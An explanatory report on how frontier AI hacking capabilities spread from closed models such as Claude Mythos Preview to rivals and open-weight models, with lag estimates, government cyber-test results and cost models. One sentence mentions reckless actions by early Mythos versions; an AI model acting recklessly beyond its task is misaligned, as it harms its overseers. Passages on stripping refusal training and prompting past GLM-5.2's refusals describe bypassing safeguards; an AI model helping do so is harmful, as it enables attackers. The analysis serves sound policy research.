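# How frontier AI capabilities spread over time, and whether shared accountability can keep pace

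## What does it mean for a frontier AI capability to spread?

A frontier AI capability is something that only the most capable AI models of the moment can do. A handful of companies build those models, so only a few developers have a new capability at first. It rarely stays with them, because other developers build models that can do the same, or a company posts a comparable model online for anyone to download. People whom the first developer would have turned away can then use the capability too. Diffusion here means this spread from the first developer to other developers and users.

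People also often use "diffusion" to mean the uptake of AI by businesses, which is a separate matter. A bank that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff adds to uptake, which matters for productivity and jobs. A company that trains a model able to find the same software flaws as another company's model adds to diffusion, even if no bank ever buys it. Diffusion matters for safety because it determines who could use a dangerous ability, and one motivated user may be enough to do damage.

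The frontier moves, so an ability stops being a frontier capability once ordinary models have it too. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and put no human defenders on the network, so this is weak evidence about a company with a good security team. Still, the break-in that had drawn attention in April was into a much less secure network.

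### Weights and safeguards

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short program that runs them. To train the model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Whoever trains a model has to pay for that compute, but someone who obtains the finished weights needs only enough hardware to run the model, so it matters a great deal who has the weights.

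The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to the developer's service or to a licensed host, usually a cloud company that runs the model under contract. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reserves the term "open-source" for models whose code and training process are also freely available to everyone.

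Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model. Some are built into the model's weights through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Others operate outside the model, on machines that the provider runs, where the provider can filter out dangerous exchanges, monitor for suspicious patterns of use, and ban accounts.

### The stages of access

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, is a good example of how a capability spreads. Anthropic withheld it from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking, and others then approached its level. The stages of this spread run roughly from the tightest control to no control.

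| Stage | Who can use the capability | Who can monitor use, refuse a user or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and a few outside testers | The developer |
| Staged access | Organisations that the developer has vetted | The developer, and a licensed host for the customers it serves |
| Public paid service | Anyone who opens an account | The developer and its hosts, over far more users |
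| Rival services | Customers of several companies | Each company, for its own model only |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who owns or rents enough hardware | Nobody for all copies; a hosting company for its own customers |
| Personal computer | Anyone with the file | Nobody |

Mythos Preview spent six weeks at the first stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, dates the first internal use to 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a later version of the test, though Anthropic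 had left out some of the browser's defences.

On 7 April Anthropic moved to staged access, which means giving a capability first to vetted users and only later, if at all, to the public. The vetted users were organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use the model without holding its weights. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says they could reach it through the company's own interface or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the Amazon version the same day. At this stage Anthropic restricted use mainly by vetting who got access. It monitored its partners' use with automated classifiers but chose not to block what the classifiers flagged, so that trusted defenders could work without interruption.

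A provider that offers a model as a public paid service keeps the same three powers. It can look for patterns of misuse, close an account or retire the model. But it has far more customers, no longer knows most of them, and depends on software to catch the bad ones. That software is fallible, and AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025. Anthropic had not opened Mythos Preview to the public by mid-November 2026, when Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that only selected organisations could use it.

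That decision applied only to Anthropic's own model. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. On 30 April, AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and no model before Mythos Preview had finished it. With ten runs each, a difference of one run is very little evidence that either model is better at the task.

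A bigger difference, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, was that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. OpenAI's safeguards still limited what paying customers could get from it, but OpenAI decided what those safeguards were. Anthropic could monitor, refuse and withdraw as before, but a user it refused could try GPT-5.5 instead. A company has these three powers only over its own model, so once two companies have the capability, neither can withdraw it alone.

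A provider can see what users ask, refuse them and withdraw a model because the model runs on its machines. Downloading ends all three powers because the copy runs on someone else's machine, with no connection to the developer. Deleting the original download page doesn't remove existing copies. The developer's filters remain on its own servers, so they don't apply to the copy. Refusal training is part of the downloaded weights, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

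They may not even need to reverse it. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could use prompts to get past the refusals of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is one consultant's account of forum posts, and it doesn't establish how much hacking followed.

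Some control remains after a model's weights are released, because the largest open-weight models need more hardware than most individuals have. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI made downloadable in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a personal computer. Most individuals would have to use a hosting company, which can monitor its customers and refuse to serve them, though it can't stop one who moves to another host or buys the machines. Moonshot's licence also requires a separate agreement from any company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. This gives Moonshot a claim against a large firm that breaks the terms, but it does very little to stop criminals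 Moonshot can't find. At the final stage, when a model with the capability fits on a personal computer, users no longer need a hosting company, so that control is lost too.

A capability may skip some stages or move through them at different speeds. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for just two weeks of extra safety work. Ding and Anderson write that Alibaba, which had built a large following with open-weight models, withheld the weights of its newest flagship. Nobody can take back weights once they are released for download, whereas a company that has second thoughts about a public service can restrict it to a few vetted users again.

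### Routes, and why the months matter

A capability can spread in four ways. Development gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to build a comparable model from scratch. Developers copy one another, either by using published research or by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Thieves can steal a closed model's weights. And a developer can choose to release its model's weights.

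The first developer cannot control a rival's budget or releases. ARI's *After Mythos*, an essay from an American policy group, concludes that rules about what each company does with its own models therefore miss much of the spread. Rivals may also develop hacking capability without aiming for it. AISI regards it as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company that wants a better programming assistant will pursue those gains anyway.

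The time a capability takes to spread matters because, while only defenders have the model, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. SC Magazine UK reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic on AISI's network test in just over three weeks. The forecast could still be right, since it was about many companies, but anyone who planned repairs around a six-month lead misjudged at least one rival.

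Open-weight models took longer, and by late 2026 they had only partly caught up. In British and American government tests in July, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The same model completed a simulated attack on a network that nobody was defending (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could finish 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded so far for an openly available model (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

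How exclusive the capability was in April is open to dispute. The security company AISLE gave eight models, some of them small or partly open, code from the examples that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the featured flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But AISLE had given them the relevant passage, which made the task easier than finding the flaw in a whole operating system and then writing the attack. These are different capabilities, and the easier one had evidently spread already. Anyone dating the start of diffusion therefore needs to specify which capability they mean.

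Sceptics also took GPT-5.5's equal scores as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares this argument with the public evidence. A real leap that a rival matched within weeks could also explain the equal scores. AISI's trend data favour this second explanation, because both models went well beyond its earlier trends in the length of cyber task a model can complete.

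### Transparency and accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can check the explanation and impose consequences. Publishing a safety report provides transparency, but it doesn't create that duty. Similarly, a restaurant that posts its own kitchen notes in the window is being transparent, but it becomes accountable when it has to admit an inspector who can shut it down.

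The Mythos Preview system card is unusually transparent. It runs to more than 200 pages, for a model that Anthropic was not selling to the public, and it includes unflattering material, such as reckless actions by early versions of the model. Outsiders did some checking too, including AISI, which published its own evaluation of the model's hacking skills. But readers have to take Anthropic's word on one important point. The company argues that human researchers produced the jump in ability without significant help from earlier AI models. It relies mainly on interviews with the people involved, and concedes that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive. External reviewers saw more of the detail and could check the account at least in part, but the card gives them no power to penalise anyone over it.

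Anthropic's published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold the model back either, according to a footnote in the card. ARI praises the restraint but worries that the next developer may not show it. It cites the allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company itself had rated high-risk for hacking, without certain safeguards that critics thought the rating required. The critics could make that complaint because OpenAI had published its safety framework, but a ruling would have required someone with the authority to examine the company and punish a breach.

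## How long does it take for a frontier capability to become widely available?

Since 2024, open-weight models have usually taken two to ten months to match the best closed models. Much of that variation comes from how people measure the lag and what they test.

### How to compute a lag

An open-weight model's lag at release is the time between the release of its weights and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag for major open-weight releases since May 2024. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, because that index puts models from different years on one scale, whereas the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its component tests from version to version.

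Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release.

The lag on a given day grows by one day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. The lag is therefore lowest when measured at release. This week's lag is usually longer, and it is the right measure of how far behind open-weight models are this week.

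Neither number predicts when an open-weight model will match the current best closed model. On 3 December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and no open-weight model had reached that score. A lag can be computed only after an open-weight model catches up, so an average of past lags leaves out whichever capabilities are still taking the longest to spread.

The lag also depends on whose models are counted. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. A company that won't run Chinese models therefore faces a much longer lag than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days, but a criminal is unlikely to avoid them.

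### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over several models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of the leading open-weight models at 3 months, or about 7 ECI points. Its May 2026 update, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), put the lag at 4 months, or 8 points, for the period since January.

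The extra month may well be noise. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 points in Epoch AI's data, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025 (150.0), and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6 (158.2). On these data alone, Kimi K2.6 could have been eight months behind or not behind at all. Some of the error is probably common to all the models, which makes comparisons between two of them more reliable than this suggests, and averaging also helps, but one month is still small relative to the uncertainty.

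The points are also not comparable between the two editions. OpenAI's o3 was almost 6 points below the best GPT-5 score in the October data, but the two models were less than 3 points apart in the May data. A rise from 7 points to 8 across editions therefore means very little.

### Hacking ability

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed public measurement of how long a dangerous capability takes to become widely available. It used 70 narrow tasks and some simulated networks.

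Each narrow task tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. AISI gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released 4 months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 5 months before it.

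The main simulated network required a 32-step corporate attack, which Mythos Preview was the first to finish. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly 7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been among the best models at hacking when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on this test must have been longer than 7 months. AISI's reported range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the second best.

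AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. A stall is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It used internal tests, so outsiders can't check that earlier figure. AISI lists other limits. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly. The test networks had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results also cover only hacking, so they don't support conclusions about other fields, such as biology.

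AISI also compared prices. The cost per task below covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | One 100-million-token network run | One solved narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and its closed match | Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| | GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and its closed match | Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

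These are the developers' advertised prices, and real costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts. At the advertised prices, a capability that reaches DeepSeek V4-Pro after five months costs about one forty-fifth of its original price. An attacker could buy about 70 network runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs help if the model fails at random, but much less if it stalls at the same step every time.

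Other measurements of hacking ability give similar results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still well below the strongest closed American models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that the newer GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, at a level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (in the copy at 4o4 AI) describes a study that found a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5. The researchers collected 291 tasks, had ten security professionals help estimate how long each would take a person, and compared models by the length of task they could complete with a 50% success rate.

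### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. A comparison of 17 benchmarks from about spring 2026 found open-weight models roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on that specific test. Either would raise the score without a matching rise in ability. Developers of open-weight models seem to do more of this, perhaps because they have fewer business customers to tell them how a model performs in real work.

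The private figure may be too high, though. People who run private tests often run open-weight models on outside hosts to keep the questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Closed developers have also had more exposure to some of the "private" questions. Both problems would widen the measured gap. Public tests likely understate the lag, but probably not by the full four months.

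Nathan Lambert makes a similar distinction in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a piece in his newsletter Interconnects that is otherwise critical of alarm over open-weight models. He writes that open-weight models have been good at quickly keeping pace on key benchmarks but have not matched closed models' ability to work reliably as agents in varied situations. That fits AISI's result that GLM-5.2 did better on narrow tasks than on a long attack.

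The lag also differs by subject, sometimes because a developer deliberately limits a capability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. It still beat its predecessor, and no independent party has verified the scores. If they are roughly right, the model's 64-day lag on the general index is a poor guide to how far behind it is at hacking.

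News reports often confuse the gap between open and closed models in points with the gap in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models using a June snapshot of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so closed models had gained 9 points since passing 51.

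By late November the gap in points had doubled. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of the increase may come from changes Artificial Analysis had made to its tests. Yet a few days later, Raschka still put Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind on the Progress Index. This can happen after a single large jump at the frontier, which adds many points to the gap at once, while the lag in time grows by only a day each day.

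The faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap a given lag creates. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. At the slower rate, the best model can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model six months behind can. At the faster rate, they are about 2.4 times as long. Faster progress therefore gives defenders a larger advantage during a six-month lag, but no more time to use it.

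### From open weights to a home computer

The last stage in a capability's spread comes when a model that has it can run on a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's measurements, includes an August 2025 estimate by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of how long this takes. They found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card, the chip that home computers use for games, matched frontier performance within a year.

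Around the same time, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged the frontier by 3 months. So most of the year-long lag for home computers came after the first open-weight match, while developers got the same performance out of smaller models. If the same pace held for hacking, a good home computer could run a model with Mythos Preview's skills by about April 2027. That projection is very uncertain, because the estimate is more than a year old and AISI's results suggest that models score well on separate tasks before they can carry out a long attack.

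### The time before release

All these lags start from the day a closed model became available, but its developer had the capability before that. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models.

Sometimes the dates are public. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI's data list both dates. The lag for o3's level of capability is 117 days longer if measured from the announcement instead of the release, though the released model may not have been identical to the announced one. Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use are another case.

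Restricted models also complicate estimates of how long capabilities take to spread, because the public may never get them. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so his measure excludes Mythos Preview and dates its level of capability from a later model that the public could use. The same applies to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported in November 2026 that only a small group of approved customers could use it. It scored 48.5% on OpenAI's own exploit-writing test, against 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI also credits the model with helping to write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, including 588 flaws that were previously unknown. Outside verification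 is limited so far, but measuring the closed frontier by public models alone will underestimate its hacking ability.

Developers of open-weight models also have their models for some time before releasing them. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, but it must have had the model for some time before that. If open and closed developers wait equally long before release, the delays cancel out, but this doesn't hold for a model like Mythos Preview, which its developer holds back on purpose.

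The known cases run from six weeks to almost four months, but they are a poor sample because companies choose which internal dates to disclose. A laboratory could be further ahead than any of these without outsiders knowing. For planning, it seems safer to treat a release date as the latest date by which a capability existed.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months had applied to Mythos Preview, counted from its announcement on 7 April, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November. AISI had warned against assuming the lag would hold, because its results didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

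The jump was large, at least by Anthropic's account. Its previous public model, Opus 4.6, found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, whereas a company executive told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". In June, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, so it had caught up with the frontier as it was just before the jump.

Kimi K3 got further in July. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, but that difference is too small to separate it from Kimi K3 on finished attacks alone.

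Kimi K3 was far behind the most capable models at writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. The two institutes gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average. This comparison is somewhat stricter than the forecast requires, because those models had their provider's safeguards switched off and the best of them were newer than April's Mythos Preview, but a score of zero would also fall far short of the forecast's bar.

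GLM-5.3, whose weights came out later in the summer, came closer on this skill. According to Epoch AI, it turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in Firefox's code but had not yet shipped them to users, so the model only had to exploit flaws that the fixes revealed. Mythos Preview could also find unknown flaws. Still, exploiting Firefox flaws was one of the skills that set Mythos Preview apart from Opus 4.6, and some form of it was available for download within seven months. Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months is similar. Counting back that far from GLM-5.3's summer release gives about January or February, before Mythos Preview, while counting back from October only just reaches Mythos Preview.

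Two company tests in November were more favourable to open-weight models. The Israeli firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and ran seven models inside its own hacking system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model, each found 86%. That gap amounts to one flaw per application. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw and the closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85, though the firm left out several other costs of a full scan. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic.

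Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested how well models could hack simulated corporate networks. As The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. These results are the best evidence that the forecast has come true, since Daybreak in November was presumably at least as strong as Mythos Preview in April. But models of very different strength can get similarly high scores on an easy test, so DeepSeek's 73% could mean that it has nearly caught up or that most of the tasks no longer require a frontier model.

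Real attacks are hard to use as evidence of how quickly capabilities spread. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the wave of critical flaws that came to light in October, which some people called "Black October", as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. But announcements of flaws rarely identify which model, if any, helped to find them.

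As of early December 2026, probably no open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview, though this is less certain than it was in July. None of these tests has shown an open-weight model matching it at both finding unknown flaws and exploiting them. The clearest evidence against a match is also the oldest, and it concerns a model that others have since overtaken. If there has been no match, then by 3 December the capability had gone unmatched by open-weight models for 240 days since its announcement, or 282 since its first internal use. Both periods are longer than AISI's 4 to 7 months. Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months runs until April 2027, and it concerned other companies' models in general, not open-weight models in particular.

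### Is the lag shrinking?

For general ability, the lag looks roughly stable at a few months. Raschka's figures rise and fall with no clear trend, and Epoch AI's change from 3 months to 4 is within the noise. In the 17-benchmark comparison, however, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards, on both public and private tests.

Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring all models since 2023 with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark can only separate models from a particular era. The 2023 models all score near the bottom of a hard modern test, in an order that is mostly chance, while current models all score near the top of a 2023 test. Both effects make open and closed models look closer together than they were.

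It is not known whether the lag in hacking capabilities is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, but the later figure describes models that had at best caught up with the frontier of February 2026, before the jump in April. Epoch AI's October figure of 6–7 months is based on a different index, so comparing it with AISI's can't show whether the lag has grown again.

Tom's Hardware speculates that Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, could fall up to nine months behind because of recently tightened limits on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind when Raschka measured it a week later, but its developers had trained it before most of these restrictions could have had an effect. Models released in the first half of 2027 will test the prediction better, particularly if AISI runs them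 on the same 70 tasks it gave GLM-5.2.

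## Why does the same capability cost less to build each year?

Developers can follow one another within months because the later ones usually spend less than the first. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of almost 4 a year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to get the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3 a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses these cases to introduce a simple model of how capabilities spread.

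### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, the quality of the chips determines how many operations a developer can buy with a dollar, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance the developer gets from those operations. An investment of i dollars buys b = h(i) operations, which give performance p = a(b), so p = a(h(i)). Compute efficiency is this relationship between investment and performance. Chips and algorithms both improve over time, so the same investment gives higher performance each year.

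Each year, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance than it did the year before, which they call the performance effect. The richest developer benefits from the performance effect as much as anyone, so cheaper training doesn't by itself erode its lead.

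Performance here means something measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing a working exploit. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes some threshold. The developer with the largest training budget normally has the best-performing model, so it tends to cross each threshold first, including the dangerous ones. Later, the access effect lets a mid-sized company reach the same threshold, and eventually an individual. The first developer can't prevent this by keeping its model private, because the others are training their own.

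In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a capability the "critical period", and expect it to be short. By the time a second developer can reproduce it, the first may have moved on to a more dangerous one.

The biggest spender is usually, but not always, the first to develop a capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A small group could therefore be the first to build a specialised biological model with a dangerous use. If the biggest spender tests its model poorly, it may also miss a capability the model already has, and users may discover it first.

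The richest developer can also lose its lead if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that the leader could barely improve, while everyone else could still catch up. Similarly, once a dangerous capability is good enough for an attacker's purpose, the attacker doesn't need the leader's model, even if that model is much better by then.

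Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide some evidence for both effects. They analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score (15%, after an adjustment for guessing) fell by a factor of 50. Matching a level that others had already reached therefore became much cheaper, although taking the lead still depended on spending. These results come from one benchmark, and the data end before the release of most of the models that now matter.

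### How long a smaller developer has to wait

The curves that Pilz and colleagues draw are conceptual, so they don't say how long diffusion takes. It is easy to add a rate. Suppose the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a capability that first cost C costs C / gᵗ. A developer whose budget is R times smaller than C can afford it once gᵗ = R, which gives

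t = ln R / ln g

If g = 4, for example, a capability that cost $100 million to build costs $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two. A developer with a sixteenth of the first developer's budget (R = 16) therefore waits two years to build it, and someone with $24,000 waits six. If the first developer keeps spending $100 million per model, after two years it gets performance that would have cost $1.6 billion at the start.

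Because the wait grows with the logarithm of R, a large budget gives less protection than one might expect. Squaring R only doubles the wait, so a developer with 1/16 of the money waits two years and one with 1/256 waits four. The wait also depends on g, and would halve for everyone if g were 16 instead of 4.

The formula assumes, as the model does, that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and developers can only use models they train themselves. The last assumption fails whenever someone releases or steals a model's weights, and the wait can then drop to zero.

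Frontier models are becoming much more expensive to train. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than 20 times as much as GPT-3, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A leader's later spending makes its next capability more expensive for others to match, but it doesn't delay them in matching a capability the leader already has.

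A follower can shorten the wait by increasing its spending. If its budget grows by a factor of s each year, the wait becomes ln R / (ln g + ln s). With g = 4, R = 16 and s = 3.5, the follower waits about 13 months instead of 24. Most followers probably can't keep up that rate of growth for long, but a company that raises a lot of money can do it for the roughly one year needed here.

The second assumption tends to fail in ways that help the leader. Large developers employ many of the best researchers and some design their own chips, so they often get efficiency gains first. They have also become less willing to share them. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the model, lists such private advances and rising budgets among the model's main limitations.

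### Estimates of g

Chips are the easier part to measure. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by a factor of about 1.49 each year since 2023. If only chips improved, a developer with R = 16 would wait almost seven years.

Better algorithms lower the cost more than cheaper chips do. Estimates of how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 60, before any savings from cheaper chips. Most of these estimates of "algorithmic progress" also count improvements in training data.

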